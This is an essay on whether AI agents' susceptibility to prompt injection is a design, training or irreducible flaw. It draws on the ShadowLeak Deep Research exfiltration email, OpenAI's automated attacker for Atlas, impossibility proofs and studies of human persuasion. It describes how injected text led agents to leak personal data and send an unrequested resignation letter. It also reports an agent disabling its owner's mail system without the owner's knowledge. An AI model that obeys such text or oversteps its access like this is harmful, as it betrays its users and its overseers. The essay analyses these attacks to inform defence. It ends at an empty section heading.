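# When an AI agent is manipulated: a flaw in the agent or in its users?

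## What it means to deceive an agent, and who could be at fault

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send messages, buy things, delete files or pay bills as well as answer questions. To do this it has to read what other people write, and some of those people are trying to misuse it. When the target is human, this is called social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into acting against their own interest or their employer's. Employers have long argued over whether to blame the person who believed the lie or the arrangements that let one mistaken belief do so much damage. The same question arises with agents, except that more parties could be at fault.

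### The human-resources email

In June 2025 the security company Radware reported a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches the web and, if the user allows it, a Gmail inbox, then writes up what it finds. The attack started with an email titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) prints much of the text. The sender mentions restructuring materials that the recipient had supposedly flagged in a meeting the previous Thursday, then lists three tasks. Two are ordinary office work (finish the role descriptions, check the budget with finance). The third is to find an employee's full name and address in the inbox. In the next few lines, which are meant for software, the sender says that the recipient's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles and should submit the details to a "compliance validation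 system".

That system was the attacker's server. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the attacker could write the instructions in white text on a white background so that a person who opened the message would not notice them.

The user then makes an innocent request for deep research on the day's emails, including a check of every source that might bear on "my new employee process". The agent reads the planted email along with the rest, picks out the name and address, and sends them off. OpenAI writes that the attack worked 50% of the time "in testing" with that request, but doesn't say who did the testing. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) also reports success in roughly half of repeated runs, but for a plainer version of the attack. The rate rose considerably when the researchers added urgency and made the destination's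 address look like part of a compliance check. Neither company says how many runs its figure is based on, so both figures are best read as meaning that the attack often worked.

Nobody is known to have lost data this way. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the researchers tested the method by emailing themselves and saw no sign that criminals had used it. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw. Radware later found a way around the protections, and OpenAI patched that in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

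Five parties are involved. The attacker wrote the email. The agent, Deep Research, is the deceived party and acted on the email. OpenAI is the provider, the company that makes the model or agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and decides what it may access; here that would be an employer that lets ChatGPT into its staff mailboxes. The user is the person the agent acts for. On a private account, the user is also the deployer, and some researchers treat the two as one. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers had two weeks to attack live agents. The paper uses "owner" for whoever configures an agent and can withdraw its permissions, and "non-owners" for everyone else who talks to it.

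The email also shows why the vocabulary of fraud fits so readily. A single email can be phishing, pretexting and prompt injection at once. Phishing is social engineering by mass or targeted messages that appear to come from a trusted sender, and this one was made to look like a note from human resources. Pretexting is social engineering by an invented identity or story, often over the telephone. Here, the meeting last Thursday and the compliance system are the pretext. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, meant to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

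### Outsiders, users and a word that changes sides

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a kind of social engineering carried out by a third party, neither the user nor the AI. This separates it from jailbreaking, in which someone coaxes a chatbot past its safety rules to get forbidden instructions. Willison (2024), the developer who coined "prompt injection", complained that people keep using the term for jailbreaking. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection requires a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. A jailbreaker may do harm, but the agent has not betrayed the person it works for, so the question of whose flaw it is differs from cases where an outsider deceives the agent as they might deceive an employee.

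Researchers do not use consistent labels for where the hostile text enters. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use the web, calls an injection "direct" when the attack alters the user's own input and "indirect" when the attack is in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page. An outsider can also manipulate an agent through conversation, as a telephone fraudster does with a person. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for mostly planting hostile text in content and neglecting manipulation through natural dialogue.

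It is safer to ask whom an agent serves than who is typing, because they can be different parties. OpenAI compares its agents to a customer service clerk who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The clerk works for the company, and a customer who claims that a refund never arrived is an outsider. If an agent did the clerk's job, people would call the customer its "user" in everyday speech, although the agent would be acting for the company.

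The word "user" becomes even more confusing when research on phishing meets research on agents. In phishing studies, the "users" are the staff who receive the bait and whom their employer tries to train. For example, one paper in the reference list of *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) has a title about improving "the fit between users and phishing training". An agent's user is instead the person the deceived agent was supposed to serve, and is often the victim of the deception.

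| | Phishing at a company | The human-resources email |
|---|---|---|
| Who believes the message | An employee | The Deep Research agent |
| Who trained the deceived party | The employer | OpenAI, as provider |
| Who decided what it could reach | The employer | The deployer |
| Whom it was acting for | The employer | The person who asked for the research |
| Who is called the "user" | The employee who was fooled | The person who asked for the research |

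In the first column, blaming the user means blaming the person who was fooled, while in the second it means blaming someone who may never have seen the message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports a public competition to attack agents, gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarize urgent emails. A fake marketing message makes the agent mark a notice about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline.

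Radware also argues that awareness courses for staff assume a person has a chance to stop, inspect the message and refuse. In the Deep Research attack, the human had no such chance. If anyone needed the training, it was the agent, which the employer cannot put through a staff course.

This is one reason to be careful when comparing agents to staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called OpenAI's comparison between prompt injection and scams on people misleading. An employee could not have read the email's white text, and one who somehow did might have wondered why human resources was writing to software.

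### Three readings of persuadability

Persuadability is the degree to which a person or an agent can be moved to act by what others say. People can agree that Deep Research was persuadable and still disagree about what kind of fact that is, and their disagreement has testable consequences.

If the vulnerability is a design defect, meaning one the maker could have avoided with a reasonable alternative design, then changing the system around the model should sharply reduce the harm with little effect on honest work, even if the model remains as easy to deceive. Radware proposes changes of this kind. It would strip hidden text from incoming mail before the model reads it, and separate the permissions for reading and acting so that an agent sorting mail cannot also send anything out. Two products built on the same model should also differ widely in how much damage a deception can cause, and good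 fixes should last. The workaround that followed OpenAI's first fix is either some evidence against this view or a sign that the fix was too narrow, and one case is not enough to tell which.

Others treat persuadability as a weakness that more or better training can reduce to an acceptable level. OpenAI has invested heavily in this approach. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company built an automated attacker from a language model for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker drafts a hostile text, tries it on a simulation of the agent, reads a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft, several times over. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. One attack found this way was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the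 agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

If this reading is right, the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the deceived party does what the attacker wanted, should fall from one trained version to the next. It should fall for attacks the trainers never saw, and especially for adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. The agent should also keep doing what honest people ask. A model that resists last year's attack emails but is deceived by this year's has only memorised particular attacks. OpenAI's account of Atlas describes the training method but doesn't show how well it works, because it gives no success rates from before and after the training.

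The third possibility is that persuadability is irreducible, meaning that nobody can remove it without removing the ability that makes the agent or person useful. One argument for this is about how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" because inside a model there is no boundary between instructions and data. The other argument would apply to any agent that acts on what it hears. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of someone who emails a request for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The statement may be true, so an agent that ignores all such statements will refuse refunds that people are owed, while one that accepts them will sometimes pay refunds based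 on false claims.

On either argument, one would expect training and filters to lower the success rate for a while, until it reached a floor where each further gain meant refusing more honest requests. The arguments differ in what they imply about people. If the trouble is that models mix up instructions and data, then staff should resist crude attacks that work on agents, because they rarely take a stranger's letter for an order from the boss. A different kind of model might resist them too. If the trouble is that a good lie looks like the truth, staff and agents should both fall for good lies, and cleverer models would help only as far as they found something to check the lie against. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their limit depends on what an agent can verify, so "irreducible" always means irreducible given the evidence available. An agent that could look up the department head's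 approval in a system the sender cannot touch would escape the dilemma for that request, though perhaps not for the next one.

The readings conflict only if a single one must apply to the whole system. In the human-resources case, the agent's willingness to believe a colleague's claim about last Thursday's meeting may be unavoidable, since an assistant that doubted every such claim would be useless in an office. Training had made the agent reluctant to send personal details to an unfamiliar address, and the attackers had to talk it out of that reluctance, so more training might have stopped them. The system's design allowed invisible text to reach the model. OpenAI holds all three positions. It keeps training its agents, doubts that anyone will ever fully "solve" prompt injection, and limits what a deceived agent can send out.

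Shapira and colleagues similarly distinguish "contingent" failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from "fundamental" ones, which may need a different architecture. They add that a single problem can involve both. For example, an engineer can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still not understand that others can see into it.

The readings can support one another. Once a maker knows that its model will sometimes be deceived, one can ask whether it was reasonable to connect that model to both a mailbox full of strangers' messages and the open web. A weakness that cannot be removed from the model can therefore be part of the case that the product is defective.

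### What caused it, who could have stopped it, who should pay

In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so to keep the secret it disabled its owner's entire mail setup without the owner's knowledge. The researchers list five parties who could be blamed: the non-owner who made the request, the agent that acted on it, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted control of the machine, and the provider whose training left the model vulnerable to this kind of pressure. They note that who is at fault depends on whether the question is how people actually assign blame, how they should assign it, or how courts decide it.

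Some of the difficulty comes earlier, because "whose flaw was it?" is at least three questions.

One way to assign fault is to ask what caused the harm, but this doesn't single anyone out. The employee's address would have stayed in the inbox without the attacker's lie. It would also have stayed there if the mail system had stripped out white text, if the model had been more suspicious, if the employer had never connected the mailbox, or if the user had made a narrower request. Only the attacker meant harm, which matters a great deal morally but helps very little with preventing the next attack.

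Another consideration is who could have prevented the harm with the least effort and loss of usefulness. In the Deep Research case, the employer's security staff were badly placed to do so, because the data left from OpenAI's servers and never crossed the company's own network. Radware concludes that even a strict list of permitted web addresses would not have helped. (Radware sells protection for agents, so it has reason to stress what customers cannot see.) The user could have made a narrower request. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes hidden instructions more effective, but people use Deep Research to read widely. OpenAI could change the agent once for everybody. The employer could have kept the agent out of the mailboxes altogether, which would have been easy to arrange but would have given up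 the whole benefit. This ranking will differ between systems, and it may well be reversed for an agent that a company has built for itself.

The last question is who should pay or face discipline. An employer can dismiss a deceived employee or even sue them, as a Scottish publisher did in *Peebles Media v Reilly*. An AI agent has no wages or job to lose. A provider can retrain it and a deployer can cut its access, but those are repairs, and a person or an organisation still has to pay. Shapira and colleagues accordingly reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions. The law of agency, which governs those who act on behalf of others, already covers who is liable when the principal, the agent or a third party suffers harm, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) examines how far its rules can extend to software. The party that pays need not be the one that caused the harm or could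 have stopped it, as with insurance.

People easily confuse whether a vendor can prevent every failure with who should answer for the loss, sometimes to their own advantage. Mick McNeil, who runs the agent vendor Deliverance AI, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. That may well be true, but the company's other claim, that the bank stays accountable when its agent fails, does not follow from it. A vendor that knows its product will sometimes be deceived might equally owe the bank a clear warning, tighter limits on what the agent can do, or a share of the loss.

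## Arguments from theory: can persuadability be removed?

Some theory supports vendors who say that nobody can catch every injection. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have published proofs that language models will always be open to some kind of manipulation. The underlying worry, that outsiders can trick a program into misusing its powers, goes back to the 1980s. Each proof depends on assumptions about how the model works and what surrounds it, and those assumptions matter more to the question of fault than the conclusion that full protection is impossible.

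### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) named the worry in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that turns written code into a form a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The company also wanted the compiler to collect statistics in a separate file, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to anything in the company's directory, which also held the billing records.

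A customer learned the name of the billing file and specified it as the file where the compiler should write its debugging notes. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy asks who is to blame and finds it hard to single anyone out. Letting customers choose the compiler's output file was a useful feature. Rejecting all output files in the company's directory would have blocked people with a good reason to write there, and rejecting only the billing file would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy says the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody widened the compiler's permissions. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

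Tymshare's first repair let the compiler state which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging notes. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to supply, so the trick fails.

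Hardy's cure did not require the compiler to screen requests more carefully, so the flaw was clearly a design defect. Deep Research looks similar, since it used the user's authority over a mailbox while following instructions in a stranger's email. But Hardy's cure works because separate lines of code wrote the statistics and the debugging notes, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. In an agent, the same code sends an address whether the instruction came from the user or from an email.

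### One stream of text

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre builds on this difference. He starts from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves slots for the values. The database engine never treats the contents of a slot as a command.

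A language model has no separate slots for instructions and data. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and all it does is predict the next token from the ones so far. David C imagines a recruiter who tells a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's reach the model as one sequence. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to give the recruiter priority, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. This is why he calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what a confused deputy can do, and adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

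This argument has a gap, because a model might still learn a distinction very well even if engineers didn't build it in. People read their employer's instructions and a stranger's letter with the same eyes, yet they can tell the two apart. David C's wording allows for this, since he calls it "very possible", not certain, that nobody will ever fully stop these attacks.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove a limit on how well trusted and untrusted text can be told apart inside a model. The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the same word gets the same vector whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, an ideal observer who guesses the source from the model's internal representations will be wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of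 the time. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two kinds of representation differ. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, the best observer is wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker who can try thousands of wordings will search for ones that cause those errors.

The overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" occurs in both kinds of text. It is less obvious for the vectors that matter, which come to reflect the surrounding words as a model processes a text. Pant and colleagues assume that these vectors overlap but don't prove it. The assumption is plausible, given how many attacks have worked. But the theorem only rules out a guarantee of perfect separation, and the error could still be very small.

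The theorem also concerns a narrower failing than susceptibility to deception. A model has this failing if its decisions about tools and refusals depend on how outside text is encoded, and not only on what the text means. Pant and colleagues prove that it is impossible to guarantee a model is free of this failing. An attacker can exploit it by, for example, adding gibberish that turns a refusal into consent. A model without the failing could still pay a refund because of a well-written lie, since the lie persuades through its meaning.

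Pant and colleagues exclude some systems from the theorem, such as those in which separate components read trusted and untrusted text, or in which software outside the model decides which tools may run. So confusability may well be irreducible in the usual kind of model, but letting such a model control the tools is still a design choice by the maker.

### Twenty sentences to even odds

Training can make an unwanted behaviour very rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough text can always bring the behaviour back.

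They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed anything. A second quantity, β, measures how easily one can tell the sources apart. On average, each sentence drawn from the ill-behaved source raises the logarithm of its odds by at least β, which amounts to multiplying the odds by e^β. Finally, Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and that the ill-behaved source averages no better than some negative number γ whatever the prompt. The theorem then states that, for any small margin ε, some prompt will push the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs a length, in sentences, of

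(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The mechanism is ordinary updating on evidence. A model continues a text as its probable source would, so a prompt full of sentences that only the ill-behaved source would write makes the model more likely to continue as that source.

Suppose that the behaviour starts with a weight of one in a million and that each sentence doubles its odds.

| Sentences read | Odds multiplied by | Weight of the ill-behaved source |
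|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 97% |

Almost all the visible change comes in the last ten sentences, so a tester who stopped after the first ten would conclude that the model was safe. Even if the maker used extra training to reduce the behaviour to one in a billion, the attacker would need only ten more sentences. Some other protections have the same weakness. Having the model write sixteen answers and picking the best-behaved one adds only four sentences to the guaranteed length. An opening instruction to behave well lengthens the attack roughly in proportion to the instruction's own length.

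Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of models. The starting weights were far smaller than one in a million, but each sentence multiplied the odds by at least about 150. With a 13-billion-parameter chat model, about three sentences were enough to draw out disagreeable behaviour. In a version of this model that had not gone through safety training, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would help an attacker.

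It is harder to say how much of this applies to an agent at work. The proof doesn't cover a behaviour that training has removed completely (α = 0), although no test could easily confirm that removal. It also assumes that evidence keeps arriving at a steady rate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested something close to this assumption by showing small models up to 128 examples of questions answered in the style of, for instance, a psychopath. The models' own answers changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off, much as in the table. But later examples added less evidence than earlier ones. If the total grew with the square root of the number of sentences (an exponent chosen only for illustration), the twenty doublings would take 400 sentences. Wolf and colleagues allow for such a slowdown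 in an appendix, and the attack still succeeds, but later.

An attacker's email is only one part of what an agent reads, alongside the maker's instructions and the user's request. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence of good behaviour, so the attacker has to write more in total. The attacker also lacks the ill-behaved source from which the proof draws its sentences, although Wolf and colleagues got similar results using a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly. They accept that a limit on prompt length could serve as a guardrail in theory. Training that pushed the required length beyond what fits in an email would be a success in practice, so makers could still treat the weakness as a training target.

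The larger problem is that the theorem describes a model slipping into a bad character, which fits jailbreaking much better than it fits the Deep Research case. When Deep Research sent the employee's address, it behaved like a helpful assistant that had accepted a false story about a compliance check.

### Refusing and serving

An agent that never acted on anything an outsider wrote would avoid being fooled by many false stories, but it would also fail at some ordinary tasks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to prompt injection, gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code the site has just sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignores this instruction can't finish the job.

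Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn their travel refund example into a short proof. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can, but the department head really approved the refund in one and an attacker invented the approval in the other. Since the agent sees the same thing in both, it pays with the same probability, p. It therefore pays the attacker with probability p and turns away the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. A cleverer agent does no better, because the proof covers every rule for choosing p.

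The proof doesn't establish whether such lookalikes exist in a given workplace. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, the most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it inside the attacker's email. Even if the forgery looks genuine, an assistant that can search the user's sent mail could look for the original.

Most frauds can be told from honest requests, though with difficulty, so an agent's maker has to choose how persuadable to make it. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 unusual requests, 10 of them fraudulent (the numbers are invented), and its maker can choose between two rules.

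| | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds refused, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Genuine requests refused, out of 990 | 10 | 99 |
| Share of refusals that stop a fraud | 1 in 3 | 1 in 12 |

The stricter rule stops four more frauds but turns away 89 more honest people, about 22 for each additional fraud stopped. It is worth adopting only if a fraud does more than 22 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were fraudulent and accuracy stayed the same, the stricter rule would turn away only about two more honest people for each additional fraud stopped. A provider that sets the same level of suspicion for every deployer will therefore set it wrongly for some of them, and a deployer often knows more than the provider about how many of its correspondents are attempting fraud.

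The table also suggests how to judge a claim that training has made an agent safer. Training that only makes the agent more suspicious moves it from the left column to the right. Training that teaches it to notice real differences between frauds and honest requests could catch nine frauds while still refusing only ten honest people. A phone call to the department head could do the same. Training cannot remove the remaining cases, in which the agent cannot get the evidence that would settle the matter.

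Filters in front of the model have a related limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a filter that rewrites incoming text, leaves all harmless text alone, and never turns a small change in its input into a large change in its output. Such a filter must also leave some text on the border of harm unchanged, because it doesn't change the harmless texts right next to it. This proof doesn't cover a filter that simply blocks messages, since blocking makes the output change abruptly. But the paper also shows that, for a finite set of texts, a filter that catches everything harmful must turn some different texts into the same output. It therefore loses information, which may include an honest person's request.

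### The price of vigilance

People face this trade-off too, because caution takes time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. He took an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of people a year and supposed that each victim lost ten hours clearing up, which averages 2.22 minutes a year across everyone. Reading web addresses carefully for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Banks also generally refunded the stolen money. Herley concludes that people who give security advice should count the listener's time and aim the advice at those most at risk.

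Herley was writing about the online public. Staff have even less to gain personally from following security advice, because much of the loss from a deceived employee falls on the employer. The advice can still be worthwhile for the employer. At Herley's rates, spending a minute a day on it would be justified if it stopped every attack and the average loss exceeded the value of about 1,640 hours of work, roughly one person's working year. A single large fraudulent payment can exceed that. An employee who skips the advice and an employer who insists on it may therefore both be reasoning correctly from what each stands to lose, which makes it harder to call the employee careless.

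Much of this doesn't apply to agents, because their reading time is worth little and they don't get bored. But it applies again when the maker has the agent ask its user to confirm every doubtful step. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about faulty website certificates had ever saved anyone from harm, and he cites research in which people learned to ignore such warnings after many false alarms. He would expect a user to approve the twentieth confirmation of the morning without reading it. Makers who rely on confirmations are shifting the burden of their agent's gullibility, and perhaps the blame for it, onto the user.

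### Are models more gullible than people?

If the trade-off applies to anyone who acts on what they hear, comparing agents to staff seems fair. But Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, think that people are much better at resisting manipulation. They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. No worker would do it. The full essay, on Schneier's blog, credits this to several layers of defence: instinct, norms learned from dealing with other people, and workplace procedures such as asking a manager. People also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all this context to similarity between texts, and so are "far more gullible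 than people".

That seems right about crude attacks but less convincing about patient ones, and the essay includes a counterexample. A man telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The managers had the instincts, the norms and the procedures, but over a long call he got them to disregard all three.

Schneier and Raghavan give more than one explanation for the weakness. They describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, and the missing interruption reflex as an engineering deficiency. They think real resistance to injection needs fundamental advances in AI science. They also admit that scientists don't know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

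The Decoder objects to the comparison for a different reason. It argues that scams exploit human inattention, trust and haste, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model, so in The Decoder's view the comparison shifts responsibility onto users or makes the failure look normal. This is a fair objection about white text on a white background, and about who can fix the problem. It doesn't work for the refund request, where a clerk and an agent would both lack the same fact. It also assumes that employers can train staff not to fall for scams.

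In a post published three months later, OpenAI kept the comparison and predicted that "a maximally intelligent AI model" will eventually resist social engineering better than a human agent, though it added that this won't always be feasible or cost-effective. The post gives no evidence for this, but the prediction is reasonable for any attack that contains a mistake the model could notice. A very capable model could also work out which facts to check and how, though that would not help with the lookalikes.

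An agent that is harder to fool than a person may still not be safe enough. An attacker gets one or two tries at a particular clerk before somebody becomes suspicious, but can practise in private on a copy of a model. An attack that works may then work on many other agents. Emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker wrote to fool one company's model also succeeded, unchanged, in most attempts on models from two other companies. An agent that falls for lies half as often as a clerk but handles ten times as many requests will make five times as many bad payments.

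### Does "cannot be eliminated" mean "not a defect"?

The proofs don't rule out a reasonable alternative design, because they cover only a model reading text, while the alternative can change any part of the product. Under the looser rule, five of ten frauds succeed. If each fraudster can obtain £5,000, the company loses £25,000. If software outside the model sends every refund above £50 to a person who checks it properly, the agent can lose at most £250 on its own. The agent is equally persuadable in both versions, but only the version without the check looks defective.

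Computing has faced this problem before. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to write data that the machine would run as a program, an attack called a buffer overflow. Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades of layered defences, including hardware that blocks anything stored as data from running and programming languages that prevent the underlying mistake. Shared memory made the attacks possible, but it did not excuse leaving out the defences once they existed. SQL injection could be prevented completely, but David C recalls that attacks still peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because so many websites had gone live without the fix.

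An alternative design also has to leave the product useful, and on this point the impossibility arguments do help the maker. An agent that summarises mail is nearly as useful if it cannot send anything to strangers. An agent that settles refunds has to act on what strangers tell it, so anyone offering that service has to accept that some frauds will succeed. If even the limited loss would be intolerable, David C advises reconsidering whether to use a language model at all. That decision lies with the deployer at least as much as with the provider.

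## Experiments on what persuades staff and what persuades models

The refund argument implies that anyone who acts on other people's word will sometimes act on a lie. It doesn't show how often this happens or which lies work. Psychologists have been measuring this in people since the 1960s, and over the past two years several groups have tried the same kinds of appeal on language models.

### Seven principles of persuasion

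Much of this research sorts appeals by a scheme from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) set out principles that lead people to say yes. The scheme now has seven principles. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Principle | Why people go along | What a fraudster might write |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | "The finance director needs this done." |
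| Commitment | They want to act in line with what they have already agreed | "You said you'd help me finish this." |
| Liking | They prefer to help people who are pleasant to them | "You always explain things so clearly." |
| Reciprocity | They feel they should return favours | "I covered for you last week." |
| Scarcity | They value what is running out, including time | "The account closes at five." |
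| Social proof | They do what similar people do | "The rest of your team has signed." |
| Unity | They favour members of their own group | "We're both from the Leeds office." |

The human-resources email that fooled Deep Research used at least two of these. It claimed "full authorization" (authority) and presented the task as a follow-up to something the recipient had raised the previous Thursday (commitment).

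The principles are labels for kinds of appeal, and researchers group these appeals differently. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a list of five that combines commitment and reciprocity. The appeals aren't inherently dishonest. Finance directors do write to their staff and accounts do close at five, so a person who gives weight to a director's request or a deadline will usually be right.

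### The nurses and the unknown doctor

The best-known experiment on authority at work took place on hospital wards in 1966. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling's team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. The caller, a stranger to all of them, gave his name as Dr Smith from psychiatry. He first had each nurse look among the ward's medicines for Astroten, supposedly a drug but really a sugar pill that the researchers had planted. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. Dr Smith told the nurse to give a patient 20 mg, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

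The nurses had good reasons to refuse the doctor's order: hospital rules did not allow medication to be ordered by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's list, and the dose was twice the maximum on the box. Even so, 21 of the 22 started to give it before a hidden observer stopped them. When 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital read a description of the same situation, 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough, because the second group were mostly students and had no impatient doctor on the line. But it suggests that employers may underestimate the risk if they judge it by asking staff what they would do.

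About half of the 21 nurses later told the researchers that they had not noticed the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone, against the rules, and became annoyed if a nurse refused. It is hard to blame only the nurses for following the ward's actual practice instead of its written policy.

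In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary hospital work. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching material, credits the chance to discuss the order with others. That is plausible, but the researchers changed three things at once, so nobody can tell which one mattered. In a simulated emergency in 2020, 24 of 48 medical teams followed a senior doctor's wrong drug order.

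These rates run from 11% to 95% within one field of work. How easily a nurse is persuaded therefore depends heavily on what she knows, whom she can ask and what consequences she will face for refusing. Differences between nurses may also matter. JoVE cites a 1995 study in which nurses who refused felt more personal responsibility than those who complied.

### Fake websites and forged friends

A website gives people more to check than a voice on the telephone. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) reported an experiment in which 22 university students and staff judged which of a series of websites were fake. Of the 19 scored sites, seven were genuine and twelve were fake. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, which should have made them more careful than people at work.

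The 22 participants judged an average of 11.6 sites correctly, slightly fewer than the 12 they would have scored by calling every site a fake. The best fake fooled 90% of them, and 15 continued without hesitation after a warning about a suspect security certificate. Age, sex, education and hours of computer use made no statistically significant difference, although a group this small could have revealed only large differences.

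Dhamija and colleagues describe three ways in which fake websites succeed. Some people don't know what the security signs mean, and may trust a picture of a padlock that anyone could paste into the page. Some fakes look so much like the original that this knowledge doesn't help. And people who come to a site to pay a bill are thinking about the bill rather than security. Almost a quarter of the participants in their study never looked at the address bar or the browser's other security signs.

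In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues tested how much more often people fall for a phishing email when it appears to come from someone they know. They used data from the internet about who knew whom among university students to forge emails between friends. When the email came from an unknown address, 15 of 94 students (16%) gave their password to a fake site, compared with 349 of 487 (72%) when it appeared to come from someone they knew. These counts are from a blog post, Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007).

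The channel also affects whether people click. *Spear Phishing Attacks* (Schneier, 2017) reproduces the summary of a field experiment in which Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a message from an invented person with a link to party pictures. Among those who received it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of those who received it on Facebook. The most common reason people gave was curiosity, but 27% said the message fitted what they were expecting, and a stranger's message about a party is less odd on Facebook than in a university mailbox.

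### The same appeals, put to models

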